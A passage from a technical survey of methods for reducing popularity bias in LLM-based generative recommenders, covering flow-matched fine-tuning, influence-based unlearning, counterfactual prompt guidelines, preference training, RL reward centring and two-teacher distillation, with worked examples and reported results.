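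Flower arranges all the titles in a prefix tree, like the one that constrained decoding uses. Suppose the training data contain *Back to the Future* six times, *Back to School* three times and *Alien* once. Each title's reward is its frequency, and the flow through any point in the tree is the sum of the rewards of the titles that can still follow:

| Text so far | Flow | Possible next words | Token rewards |
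|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 10 | Back, Alien | 9/10, 1/10 |
| Back | 9 | to | 9/9 |
| Back to | 9 | the, School | 6/9, 3/9 |
| Back to the | 6 | Future | 6/6 |

The reward for a token is the flow after it divided by the flow before it:

$$R(s_t,y_{t+1})=\frac{F(s_{t+1})}{F(s_t)}$$

Here *s_t* is the text so far, *y_{t+1}* is the next token and *F* is the flow. Multiplying the rewards along a path gives the title's share of the data. For *Back to the Future*, this share is 0.9 × 1 × 0.667 × 1 = 0.6. Flow networks usually have to learn the flows, but in a tree only one route leads to each point, so addition gives them.

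The flow loss compares the model's probabilities with these rewards over every stretch of a title, from point *m* to point *n*:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(m,n)=\left(\sum_{t=m}^{n-1}\log\pi_\theta(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})-\sum_{t=m}^{n-1}\log R(s_t,y_{t+1})\right)^2$$

*Back to the Future* contains ten stretches of consecutive words, counting single words. Suppose the model gives "Back" a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.90 and "the" a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.667. The loss is 0.003 for the first error alone and 0.033 for the second. For the stretch that contains both, it is 0.056, more than their sum, so the loss penalizes small advantages that build up along a title.

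The full loss adds this to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Flower}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{titles}}\sum_{m<n}\mathcal{L}_R(m,n)$$

The ordinary part of the loss uses the logged data. For the flow part, the model generates a batch of titles during training, and the loss corrects the probabilities along each title. If the model generates a title too often, the loss also corrects it more often.

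The basic flow target is the same for every user, so on its own it would give everyone the same ranking, with the most frequent titles at the top. To personalize it, Flower takes a preference score *p_ui* for each user and item from SASRec, the conventional recommender, and divides the logarithm of the token reward by that score. After "Back to", the rewards are 0.667 for "the" and 0.333 for "School". For a user with preference scores of 0.3 for *Back to the Future* and 0.9 for *Back to School*, they become 0.26 and 0.30, so *School* moves ahead. The adjusted rewards no longer add up to 1, so the model can't match them all exactly, and titles are no longer guaranteed to appear in proportion to their frequency.

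Whether Flower makes recommendation lists fairer therefore has to be tested. Gao and colleagues did so on three Amazon datasets:

| Method | HR@5, CDs | HR@5, games | HR@5, films | DGU@10, CDs | DGU@10, games | DGU@10, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.0851 | 0.0544 | 0.1072 | 0.184 | 0.167 | 0.138 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0715 | 0.0466 | 0.1134 | 0.217 | 0.151 | 0.123 |
| IFairLRS, weights only | 0.0762 | 0.0568 | 0.1170 | 0.217 | 0.144 | 0.159 |
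| Flower | 0.0885 | 0.0799 | 0.1199 | 0.075 | 0.108 | 0.076 |

Flower was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on all three datasets and brought exposure much closer to that in the data. DGU, the gap between the most and least favoured groups, fell by 65% on CDs, 28% on games and 38% on films. On films, however, MGU, the average gap, only fell from 0.028 to 0.026.

The decoding method D³, which also uses SASRec, was more accurate than Flower on CDs and films but had much worse DGU. (The text of the paper names games as the one dataset where D³ was more accurate, but its own results show the opposite.)

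Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use SASRec's scores, so some of Flower's gain in accuracy may come from them. On films, a version of Flower without the scores had an NDCG@5 of 0.0930, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. But on CDs, the version without the scores had a higher NDCG@5 than either version with them, so the flow term can improve accuracy by itself.

Supervising individual tokens seems to matter. On the games data, Gao and colleagues also split titles into pieces of five or ten tokens, or treated each title as a single piece. Accuracy, fairness and diversity all improved as the pieces got smaller. They averaged the results over the whole training run, so part of the improvement may come from faster learning.

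Flower needs the full tree of titles, a trained conventional recommender and extra generation during training. The weight λ on the flow loss must also be tuned carefully, because the flow loss can be thousands of times larger than the ordinary loss. On CDs, a λ of about 0.005 worked best. At 0.001 or below, the model behaved much like one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and at much higher values its performance collapsed.

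Flower's default target is the training distribution, so it can stop the model from exaggerating popularity differences but keeps the inequality already in the data. In the small tree, *Alien* should still get only 10% of the recommendations. If an older recommender had hidden *Alien* from most users, Flower would preserve that effect. A developer who wants a flatter distribution can change the rewards at the ends of the tree. For example, replacing the frequencies with their square roots would change the target from 60%, 30% and 10% to 47%, 33% and 19%. A model trained with Flower can also go through preference training afterwards.

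### Removing the influence of biased examples

All the methods so far require another round of fine-tuning. FUDLR, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, instead looks for the training examples that contribute most to the bias, then estimates what the model would be like if it hadn't been trained on them.

The first stage needs a differentiable measure of bias, *B*. For popularity, this is the average popularity of all items, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one. FUDLR then estimates how much each training example *k* contributes to *B*:

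$$I_k=-\nabla B^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_k$$

Here ∇ℒ_k is the gradient of the example's loss, ∇*B* is the gradient of the bias measure, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If *I_k* is positive, giving the example more weight would increase the bias, so removing it should reduce the bias.

Removing every such example could discard a lot of useful data. FUDLR therefore learns a removal score between 0 and 1 for each example and removes those that score above 0.5. The learned scores balance three goals: the removed examples should contribute a lot to the bias, have a low training loss, and be few in number.

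The second stage updates the parameters in one step:

$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\in\text{removed}}H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_k$$

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and each example is a number *x* with a loss of ½(θ − *x*)². The best θ is the mean, which is 3 for the examples 1, 1, 2 and 8. To remove the 8, FUDLR would take its gradient, 3 − 8 = −5, and divide it by 4, the number of examples, since *H* is 1 here. Adding the result, −1.25, gives θ = 1.75. Retraining on the other three examples would give 1.33. The estimate gets closer to the retrained value as the removed examples become a smaller part of the data.

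A language model has far too many parameters for the full calculation. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore update only the last layer of the small adapter trained during fine-tuning, and they consider only a random 10% of the training examples for removal. On MovieLens, correcting and testing the model took 1.3 hours, compared with 35 hours for training and testing BIGRec. The correction avoids a second training run, but developers still have to complete the first one.

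The improvement was tiny. HR@5 on MovieLens rose from 0.0220 to 0.0226, or from 110 hits to 113 among 5,000 test cases. The tail's share of the top five rose from 32.6% to 32.8%, a gain of about 55 of the 25,000 places. On video games, the tail's share rose from 41.6% to 42.1%. The paper reports a higher ARP as an improvement, although lower is usually considered better, so the tail's share is the safer measure here.

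FUDLR shifted exposure more when it selected examples only for their effect on bias. The tail's share rose to 37.0%, but the number of hits fell to 92. The drop is partly due to the bias measure, which keeps improving as the recommended items get less popular, even once they are less popular than users' own choices. A measure of how far the recommendations' group shares are from the data's would suit popularity bias better, and FUDLR should be able to use one as long as it is differentiable.

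### Changing the prompt with counterfactual guidelines

NPRec leaves the language model's parameters as they are. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, add short descriptions of the user's taste to the prompt and try to exclude descriptions that fit almost everyone. The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads users' histories and next choices in the training data and writes guidelines such as "Family-Oriented Themes". A clustering method merges similar ones into a shared pool.
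2. A small neural network scores how well each guideline fits a user and a candidate item. It then scores the guideline again with the user and item information blanked out, leaving only the item's popularity. NPRec subtracts the second score, multiplied by β, from the first.
3. The guidelines with the highest remaining scores go into the prompt, and the language model chooses from a list of candidates.

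The second score is counterfactual because it estimates how well the guideline would fit if only popularity were known. Suppose "1990s drama" scores 0.80 for a user and 0.60 from popularity alone, while "dramas about overcoming injustice" scores 0.65 and 0.20. With β = 1, subtracting the second score from the first leaves 0.20 and 0.45, so the more specific guideline ranks higher. In one MovieLens example, NPRec replaced a guideline about 1990s drama, which was more common than 94% of the pool, with one about people overcoming social, legal or personal adversity, which was more common than 31%.

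Li, Yang and colleagues tested NPRec on lists of 20 candidates, two of which the user had chosen. GPT-3.5 put a chosen film first for 36% of MovieLens users with NPRec's guidelines and 24% without them. Recall in the top two was 0.347 with the full method and 0.253 without the subtraction. The subtraction made much less difference on CDs (0.323 against 0.315) and books (0.329 against 0.309).

The evidence on exposure is weaker. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the items that NPRec ranked first were more popular on average than those ranked first by two methods that fine-tune the model to reduce bias. For CDs and books, NPRec covered more of the less popular half of the catalogue than either method. But the comparison has no exposure figures for uncorrected Qwen, so it doesn't show whether NPRec reduced the bias.

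Changing the guidelines changed GPT-3.5's first choice in 97% of cases on MovieLens, so their quality matters a lot. On books, GPT-3.5's recall was 0.294 with no guidelines and 0.143 with random ones. Small models can follow good guidelines even though they write poor ones. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model's recall on MovieLens rose from 0.214 with its own guidelines to 0.255 with GPT-3.5's. A service could therefore use a large model to write the pool of guidelines in advance and a smaller one to make the recommendations.

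NPRec is hard to compare with the other methods because it used short candidate lists and language models that had not been fine-tuned for recommendation. A fine-tuned model that generates items from a full catalogue may be less influenced by new text in its prompt. Developers could also include the guidelines in the fine-tuning prompts, but they would then have to retrain the model, which NPRec otherwise avoids.

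### Matching the correction to the cause

Each method is meant to correct a different fault, so diagnosis should come first. For example, if the model's average probabilities match the data but its ranked lists don't, reweighting item groups is unlikely to help much.

| Method | Cause it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and Substitution | Head items dominate the training examples | They teach the model choices that users never made |
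| IFairLRS weights | Groups have different shares of the targets and the histories | They do little if the shares already match |
| IFairLRS re-ranking | Ranking gives the head too many places | It makes the same adjustment for every user |
| Token weights | Rare code tokens have few training examples | They miss rare items whose tokens are common |
| Flower | The model's probabilities exaggerate the frequency of popular titles | It keeps the inequality in the data |
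| FUDLR | Some training examples push predictions towards popular items | It changed exposure very little in tests |
| NPRec | The language model relies on what is generally popular instead of the user's taste | Poor guidelines make the recommendations worse |

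## Preference training and reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Many developers train a generative recommender a second time after supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, they show the model pairs of items and train it to favour the preferred item over the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own recommendations, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Either method can reduce popularity bias or make it much worse, depending on which items developers use as the rejected examples and what they reward.

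### What a rejected item teaches the model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a prompt *x* with the user's history, a preferred item *w* (usually the one the user chose next) and a rejected item *l*. Chen, Tan and colleagues, in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, give the loss for one pair as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l\mid x)}\right)$$

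Here π_ref is the fine-tuned model before preference training, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from π_ref.

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a niche film a probability of 0.05 and a bestseller 0.20, and the user chose the niche film. At the start of preference training, the ratio of each film's current probability to its fine-tuned probability is 1, and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the niche film to 0.08 and lowers the bestseller to 0.15, the loss with β = 1 falls to 0.38. The bestseller is still more probable, because the loss measures only how much the niche film's probability has changed relative to the bestseller's since fine-tuning.

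How often each item appears as the rejected one matters a great deal. Take users with the same history, and let *p(i)* be the share who chose item *i* and *r(i)* the probability that the developer draws *i* as the rejected item. Pairs that prefer A to B occur in proportion to *p(A)r(B)*, and the opposite pairs in proportion to *p(B)r(A)*. The loss is therefore lowest when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p(A)\,r(B)}{p(B)\,r(A)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

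Suppose 80% of these users chose a bestseller and 20% a niche item, and the fine-tuned model exaggerates this to 90% and 10%. With β = 1, four ways of choosing the rejected item give these results:

| Rejected item | Bestseller's probability at the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Both items equally often | 97% |
| In proportion to users' choices (80:20) | 90% |
| In proportion to the model's probabilities (90:10) | 80% |
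| Always the less popular item | Approaches 100% |

Choosing the rejected items at random worsens the exaggeration for these users, because the bestseller appears as the preferred item more often than other items do, but as the rejected item no more often. Choosing them from the model's own recommendations brings the model back in line with the data. In practice, training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and *p* differs between users with different histories, so random rejection can strengthen each user's own favourites instead of one common bestseller.

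In their test without user histories, Gao and colleagues tried something close to the last row. For each pair, they picked a film at random as the preferred one and a less popular film as the rejected one. DPO left the output further from the training data than ordinary fine-tuning did (Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.45 versus 0.18). Because the pairs favoured popular films, this result is weak evidence of how DPO would perform with better pairs.

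### S-DPO, RosePO and SPRec

S-DPO, the method of Chen, Tan and colleagues, compares the preferred item with several randomly chosen rejected items at once. If *r_i* is β times the logarithm of item *i*'s probability ratio, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-DPO}}=-\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+\sum_l e^{r_l}}$$

The rejected items share the downward push in proportion to exp(*r*). If there are three, with *r* values of 1, 0 and −1, they get 67%, 24% and 9% of it. Chen, Tan and colleagues describe this as a focus on hard cases, meaning wrong items that the model is likely to recommend. But *r* measures only the change since fine-tuning. It is zero for every item at the start, so a bestseller that fine-tuning made too probable gets no extra push then.

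The S-DPO paper tested models on picking one item from a list of candidates. On LastFM music data, S-DPO picked correctly 66% of the time, compared with 45% for LLaRA, a fine-tuned model without preference training. The paper doesn't report exposure.

Liao, He and colleagues (2024), in *RosePO*, choose the rejected item deliberately, in one of three ways:

- To improve accuracy, they reject an item that the fine-tuned model scored above the right answer.
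- To stop the model from relying on surface similarity, they reject the item whose text most resembles the user's history.
- To reduce popularity bias, they draw the rejected item in proportion to its popularity.

A rejected item may be one the user would have liked. For a fan of romantic films who chose *The Bridges of Madison County*, rejecting *Before Sunrise* is more doubtful than rejecting *Toy Story*. RosePO therefore uses SASRec, a conventional recommender, to estimate the probability ε that the user really prefers the rejected item:

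$$\varepsilon=\frac{e^{s_l}}{e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}}$$

Here *s_w* and *s_l* are SASRec's scores for the preferred and rejected items. If those scores are 2 and 1, ε is 0.27, so the training target is a 73% probability for the preferred item instead of 100%.

With popularity-based rejection, the recommendations became less popular relative to users' histories on all three datasets (films, books and games). Accuracy, measured as the share of right answers ranked first among 20 candidates, rose from 46.7% to 47.6% on films and from 51.7% to 53.3% on books.

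Liao and colleagues also tested a mixture of the three methods, measuring popularity bias with a log popularity difference like the one described earlier. The difference fell from 0.246 to 0.174 on Steam games and hardly changed on films (0.186 to 0.184). On books, the fine-tuned model was already recommending books less popular than those in users' histories. The mixture widened that gap, from −0.258 to −0.330, although Liao and colleagues count the change as an improvement.

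SPRec, a 2025 method, alternates DPO with supervised fine-tuning. As Li and colleagues describe it, each DPO pair uses a logged choice as the preferred item and an item the model generated as the rejected one. The more often the model generates an item, the more often DPO pushes it down, and the push should weaken as the model generates it less. In the calculation above, this was the approach that restored the 80:20 split.

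### Starting from ordinary fine-tuning or from Flower

Gao and colleagues compared several second-stage training methods, starting from either an ordinary fine-tuned model or one trained with Flower, their method for matching token probabilities to item frequencies. Besides S-DPO and RosePO with popularity-based rejection, they tested DMPO, which also uses several rejected items, and PPO, a common RL algorithm. The table gives the gap between popularity groups (DGU@10).

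| Second stage | CDs, ordinary | CDs, Flower | Games, ordinary | Games, Flower | Films, ordinary | Films, Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.217 | 0.075 | 0.151 | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| PPO | 0.246 | 0.085 | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.083 |
| S-DPO | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.073 |
| RosePO | 0.105 | 0.127 | 0.286 | 0.305 | 0.145 | 0.188 |
| DMPO | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.043 | 0.076 | 0.072 |

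S-DPO roughly halved the gap left by ordinary fine-tuning and raised HR@5 on all three datasets, including from 0.0466 to 0.0900 on games. Choosing the rejected items at random evidently didn't make the bias worse here. A likely reason is that the model learned to use users' histories better, which would also explain the gain in accuracy.

S-DPO after ordinary fine-tuning did better than Flower alone on games and films, in both accuracy and DGU. A developer who already plans a preference stage may therefore gain little from Flower. On games, S-DPO was more accurate when it started from the ordinary model (0.0900 against 0.0834). DMPO's results also look good, but its figures on films are almost identical to those of Flower alone on every measure, which may be due to a copying error.

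RosePO narrowed the gap on CDs but nearly doubled it on games. Gao and colleagues conclude that it pushed popular items down too far. DGU can't confirm this, but the results with Flower support it. Flower starts closer to the data, so too strong a push should overshoot the target by more, and RosePO's gap was larger after Flower on all three datasets.

The formula for DPO shows how this can happen. Suppose a bestseller and a niche item account for 80% and 20% of all choices, but one group of users chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, and the fine-tuned model has learned the group's preferences correctly. If developers sample rejected items in proportion to their overall shares, the bestseller's probability for this group falls to 36% with β = 1 and to 17% with β = 0.5, so the niche item ranks first even though the group chooses the bestseller more often.

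PPO made the gap worse in every column. Gao and colleagues had used each title's frequency in the training data as its reward, and the result follows from what RL aims for. If training also penalizes departures from the fine-tuned model, with β as the weight of the penalty, the ideal outcome is

$$\pi^*(i\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i\mid x)\,e^{r(x,i)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *r(x, i)* is the reward and *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose three titles have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the fine-tuned model has learned these exactly, and each title's reward is its share. With β = 0.1, RL moves the probabilities to 97.5%, 2.4% and 0.1%. Flower avoids this by matching the same rewards instead of maximizing them.

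### Rewards from a conventional recommender

A simple reward is 1 if the model names the item the user chose and 0 otherwise. Because most attempts get 0, some developers instead use a conventional recommender's score, which can be higher for a near miss than for a poor suggestion.

Li and colleagues studied this reward in November 2026. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on Amazon beauty and sports products, then trained it further with GRPO. This RL algorithm has the model generate a group of candidates for each prompt, 16 in this case, and gives each candidate *j* an advantage:

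$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here *r̄* and *s_r* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes candidates with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

With SASRec's score as the reward, this training caused the narrowing described earlier, in which the hit rate on beauty products barely moved. To find the cause, Li and colleagues split the score for user *u* and item *i* into two parts:

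$$r(u,i)=m(i)+\varepsilon(u,i)$$

The first part, *m(i)*, is the item's average score over many users' histories. The second is the difference between this user's score and that average. They estimated the averages from 4,000 training histories, then trained separate models on each part. The table gives their results for models that generate semantic IDs.

| Reward | HR@10, beauty | Distinct items ranked first, beauty | HR@10, sports | Distinct items ranked first, sports |
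|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 0.0851 | 1,317 | 0.0473 | 840 |
| Random numbers | 0.0849 | 1,313 | 0.0476 | 840 |
| Exact match with rank penalty | 0.0876 | 1,659 | 0.0495 | 788 |
| SASRec's score | 0.0843 | 837 | 0.0418 | 169 |
| Item's average only | 0.0318 | 32 | 0.0306 | 15 |
| Score minus the average | 0.0813 | 1,830 | 0.0433 | 699 |
| Score minus the average, rescaled | 0.0818 | 1,915 | 0.0464 | 1,652 |

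When Li and colleagues rewarded only the average, the top recommendations for all 15,750 beauty users came from just 32 products. The exact-match reward, which also penalizes wrong items that the model ranks highly, caused no such collapse, although they trained that model with a higher learning rate. A random reward had almost no effect, so RL doesn't narrow the recommendations by itself.

When SASRec ranked the catalogue itself, it put 3,407 distinct beauty products first, so a language model that had fully learned its scores should have produced rankings about as varied. The narrowing probably occurred because the model learned the average part of the reward first. That part favours the same items in every prompt, whereas the user-specific part takes many examples to learn. In tests with one token per item, a higher learning rate left even fewer distinct items.

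GRPO already subtracts an average, but it takes that average over one user's candidates, which leaves an item's advantage over other items intact. For the same reason, rescaling SASRec's scores separately for each user didn't fix the problem, and the number of distinct beauty items fell further, to 699.

### Removing each item's average

The correction that Li and colleagues call centring subtracts an item's average across users. In this invented example with two items and three users, the left half gives SASRec's scores and the right half the centred rewards:

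| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average | User 1, centred | User 2, centred | User 3, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestseller | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Niche item | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

With the raw scores, training favours the bestseller for all three users. With the centred rewards, it favours the bestseller for users 1 and 2 and the niche item for user 3.

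User 3's raw score for the bestseller was still higher, 6 against 4. Centring rewards items that a user likes more than other people do, and these may not be the items the user likes most. This could explain the lower accuracy on beauty products, where centring reduced HR@10 to 0.0813, significantly below both the fine-tuned model and the model trained on raw scores.

The second correction also divides each centred reward by the standard deviation of the item's scores across users. Without this step, items with widely varying scores can receive larger rewards from the users who like them. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.41 for the bestseller and 0.82 for the niche item, so the bestseller's rewards become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and the niche item's become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rescaling helped most on sports products, where the number of distinct items ranked first rose from 699 with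 centring alone to 1,652 with both corrections, almost ten times as many as with raw scores. The share of the catalogue appearing in top-ten lists rose from 15% with raw scores to 27% with centring and 44% with both corrections.

Users who had chosen items of medium popularity benefited most. On sports products, their hit rate fell from 0.0123 to 0.0054 with raw scores, but was 0.0114 with centring and 0.0149 with rescaling. On beauty products, users who had chosen popular items had a lower hit rate with rescaling (0.1416) than with raw scores (0.1556).

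A partial correction may be a better compromise. Subtracting half of each item's average score left 1,349 distinct beauty items with a hit rate of 0.0850, almost the same as before RL on both measures. A direct penalty on popular items did about as well on beauty (1,377 items and 0.0852) but left only 349 items on sports. Popularity explains only part of the variation in items' average scores, 38% for beauty products and 67% for sports products. A ten times larger penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model hardly helped on either dataset.

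The narrowing isn't specific to SASRec. Li and colleagues tried four conventional recommenders on both datasets, with semantic IDs and with one token per item. Raw scores reduced the number of distinct items recommended in all 16 combinations, and both corrections raised it again. They found the same pattern on beauty products with language models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. These results show that the corrections widen the range of recommendations, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether each popularity group's exposure matches its share of the data.

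### A better top ten and a worse list of candidates

An exact-match reward has another drawback. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the whole ranking instead of just the top. The lower positions matter because a service's ranking model often chooses from hundreds of generated candidates.

One study fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five Amazon datasets, then trained it with GRPO, using an exact-match reward with a rank penalty. The evaluation scored every item in the catalogue, so beam search couldn't affect the results. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the fine-tuned model, and the anchor is the study's own correction.

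| Data | NDCG@10, GRPO | HR@50, GRPO | HR@500, GRPO | NDCG@10, with anchor | HR@500, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office products | +0.95 | −1.52 | −5.14 | +1.05 | −0.70 |
| Industrial products | +0.43 | +0.02 | −1.51 | +0.37 | +0.40 |
| Beauty | +0.38 | +0.33 | −0.49 | +0.47 | +0.23 |
| Toys | +0.40 | +0.24 | −0.04 | +0.31 | +0.42 |
| Sports | +0.01 | −0.47 | −0.67 | +0.05 | +0.23 |

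On office products, RL improved the first results but reduced the number of correct items in the top 500 by about a tenth. The effect was much smaller elsewhere. On toys, two fewer users out of 5,000 had the correct item in their top 500, although the loss in the top 200 was larger (0.62 points).

Negative advantages cause this. The log records only one next item per user, so GRPO treats the other 15 candidates in each group of 16 as wrong, even though they are the model's most plausible alternatives. Suppose black printer ink is among the candidates for 100 printer owners, every group contains the right answer, and ink is the right answer for 5 owners. With a plain exact-match reward, the right answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each other candidate gets −0.26. Ink's total is 5 × 3.87 − 95 × 0.26 ≈ −5, so training makes the model less likely to recommend it overall. To break even, an item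 must be right in one of every 16 groups it appears in.

Because the model generalizes, ink also falls in the rankings of similar users. If it drops out of the candidates for someone who wants it, the group contains no correct item, every reward is zero, and GRPO does nothing to bring it back. Items that the model rarely generates receive no penalties, so they rise above ink in the rankings.

Three experiments support this account:

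- When Chen, Yang and colleagues removed the negative advantages, HR@500 on office products rose by 1.2 points instead of falling, but the gain at the top disappeared too. With only negative advantages, HR@500 fell by about 20 points.
- Before RL, they added up the advantages each item would receive. The office users whose next item had one of the most negative totals lost 27 points of HR@500, while those whose next item had a positive total gained about 3.
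- DPO lowered HR@500 on office products by 4.1 points when the rejected item came from the fine-tuned model's own top candidates. With random rejected items, it stayed about the same.

The DPO result is a reason for caution about using the model's own recommendations as rejected items, the method that looked best in the earlier calculation. That calculation assumed that developers sample rejected items in proportion to the model's probabilities. Beam search returns the same top candidates each time, so plausible items can be used as rejected items far more often than under proportional sampling.

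The anchor is an extra loss term that penalizes changes since fine-tuning in the relative probabilities of 16 items per prompt. These items are outside the group but share their first one or two code tokens with a candidate. Suppose three such items have relative shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. If RL halves all three probabilities, the shares stay the same and there is no penalty. If RL halves only the first, the shares become 33%, 40% and 27%, and the penalty is 0.059 before weighting. The term recovered most of the lost recall on office products and all of it elsewhere, and it kept the gains at the top.

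Chen, Yang and colleagues don't split their results by popularity, so it is unknown whether the lost items are mainly popular or niche. The break-even rule suggests that GRPO pushes down items that the model generates too often relative to how often users choose them. This fits Li and colleagues' finding of a wider range of beauty products with the same kind of reward. A possible drawback of the anchor is that it preserves the fine-tuned model's order outside the group, including any popularity bias in that order.

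### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, which gives the student more information than a single right answer would. In on-policy distillation, the student generates item codes itself and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each step.

Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation*, describe two ways on-policy distillation can pass on popularity bias. A teacher that favours popular items raises the probability of their tokens in the student. The student then generates the codes of popular items more often, so it gets little guidance on the codes of tail items. In a test on MovieLens, having the student learn from more of the teacher's most probable tokens increased the share of head items it generated but hardly changed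 its accuracy.

HERO uses two teachers to train a student model, and the service runs only the student. The head teacher trains on all the examples with head targets and a random 10% of those with tail targets. The tail teacher trains on all the examples with tail targets and a random 10% of those with head targets. The student learns from the tail teacher when the right answer is a tail item and from the head teacher otherwise. For tail items, the student also learns the teacher's probabilities along the correct code, even if it would never have generated that code. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answer continues alongside the training from the teachers.

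Yi and colleagues measure bias by dividing the head's share of exposure by its share of users' choices, doing the same for the tail, and dividing the head's result by the tail's. If the head gets 80% of exposure and 60% of choices, the ratio is (0.8/0.6)/(0.2/0.4) = 2.67. A ratio of 1 means exposure matches choices. The table gives the ratio's distance from 1 and the hit rate for tail items, in the top 240 for the Chinese wholesale site 1688 and the top 20 for the other datasets. The head cut-off is 4,096 training interactions on 1688, 33 on beauty, 44 on pet supplies and 783 on MovieLens.

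| Data | Tail hit rate, fine-tuned | Tail hit rate, one teacher | Tail hit rate, HERO | Distance from 1, fine-tuned | Distance from 1, one teacher | Distance from 1, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.542 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Beauty | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.4 |
| Pet supplies | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| MovieLens | 0.065 | 0.081 | 0.100 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

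Distillation from one teacher increased popularity bias on the 1688 and beauty datasets but reduced it on pet supplies and MovieLens. HERO did better on every dataset, but on beauty products, the head's exposure relative to demand was still about 13 times the tail's.

Choosing each example's teacher by its target matters more than having two teachers. On 1688, averaging the two teachers' probabilities for every example gave a distance of 1.23, and using the head teacher alone gave 2.74. Using the tail teacher alone kept the distance at 0.48 but lowered the overall hit rate from 0.582 to 0.546. Without the extra training along tail items' correct codes, the distance was 0.74. Yi and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning with tail targets weighted from 0.5 to 8, and none of these runs matched HERO's accuracy.

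In an online test on 1688's homepage from September 24 to October 9, 2026, the value of goods sold was 3.4% higher with HERO than with the existing generative recommender (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%). Users saw and clicked on more tail items, and the click rate on those items also rose, which suggests that the additional exposure went to people who wanted them. The existing recommender had not gone through a second training stage, so some or all of the gain may come from further training rather than from the use of two teachers. In offline tests, though, extra fine-tuning on the same recent data slightly lowered accuracy.

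### Rewards for generated queries

Lin, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Rec-R1*, used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite shoppers' queries for a fixed search system. The reward was the NDCG@100 of the products that the system returned.

They compare this with supervised fine-tuning on queries written by GPT-4o. In their test, a student trained that way performed about as well as GPT-4o but no better. They argue that a student trained by imitation can never outperform its teacher. This is true on average if both models sample their queries, but a student that always writes its most probable query could do better than a teacher that samples.

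RL outperformed the teacher model, GPT-4o. In keyword search for video games, NDCG was 12.4 with the original queries, 26.1 with GPT-4o's rewrites and 33.9 with Rec-R1's. For office products, the original queries scored 24.0, while the Qwen model's rewrites scored 20.0 before training and 34.6 after. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test by more than 27 points, while RL did not lower it.

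Lin and colleagues don't measure how popular the queries or products are. Their reward gives no credit for repeating the keywords a teacher model uses most often, so it could remove a source of bias in models trained on another model's output. But they suggest that live services could take the relevant products from click logs. Popular products appear more often in those logs, so queries that find bestsellers would earn more reward. A developer could check for this bias by comparing how often each query and product appears before and after RL.

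## Deciding whether a correction is worth keeping

A correction usually gives up some hits on popular items in exchange for more exposure or more hits in the tail. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the recommendations should match. Metrics can't settle that, because each one has a target built in.

### Three targets

Suppose a service has only two users. Ana chose nine head items and one tail item, and Ben chose two head items and eight tail items, so head items made up 55% of their choices. A developer could aim for any of these:

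- **Past consumption.** Head items get 55% of all recommendations, whoever receives them.
- **Each user's own appetite for popular items.** Head items get 90% of Ana's recommendations and 20% of Ben's.
- **Equal exposure for every item.** If the head is the top 20% of the catalogue, it gets 20% of the recommendations for both users.

Matching past consumption is the least demanding target because it requires only that the model add no bias of its own. Developers can check it using only the log, and it protects producers of tail items from losing their existing audience. But a model can meet this target while recommending one user's bestsellers to another, and the target preserves any effect an older recommender had on the log.

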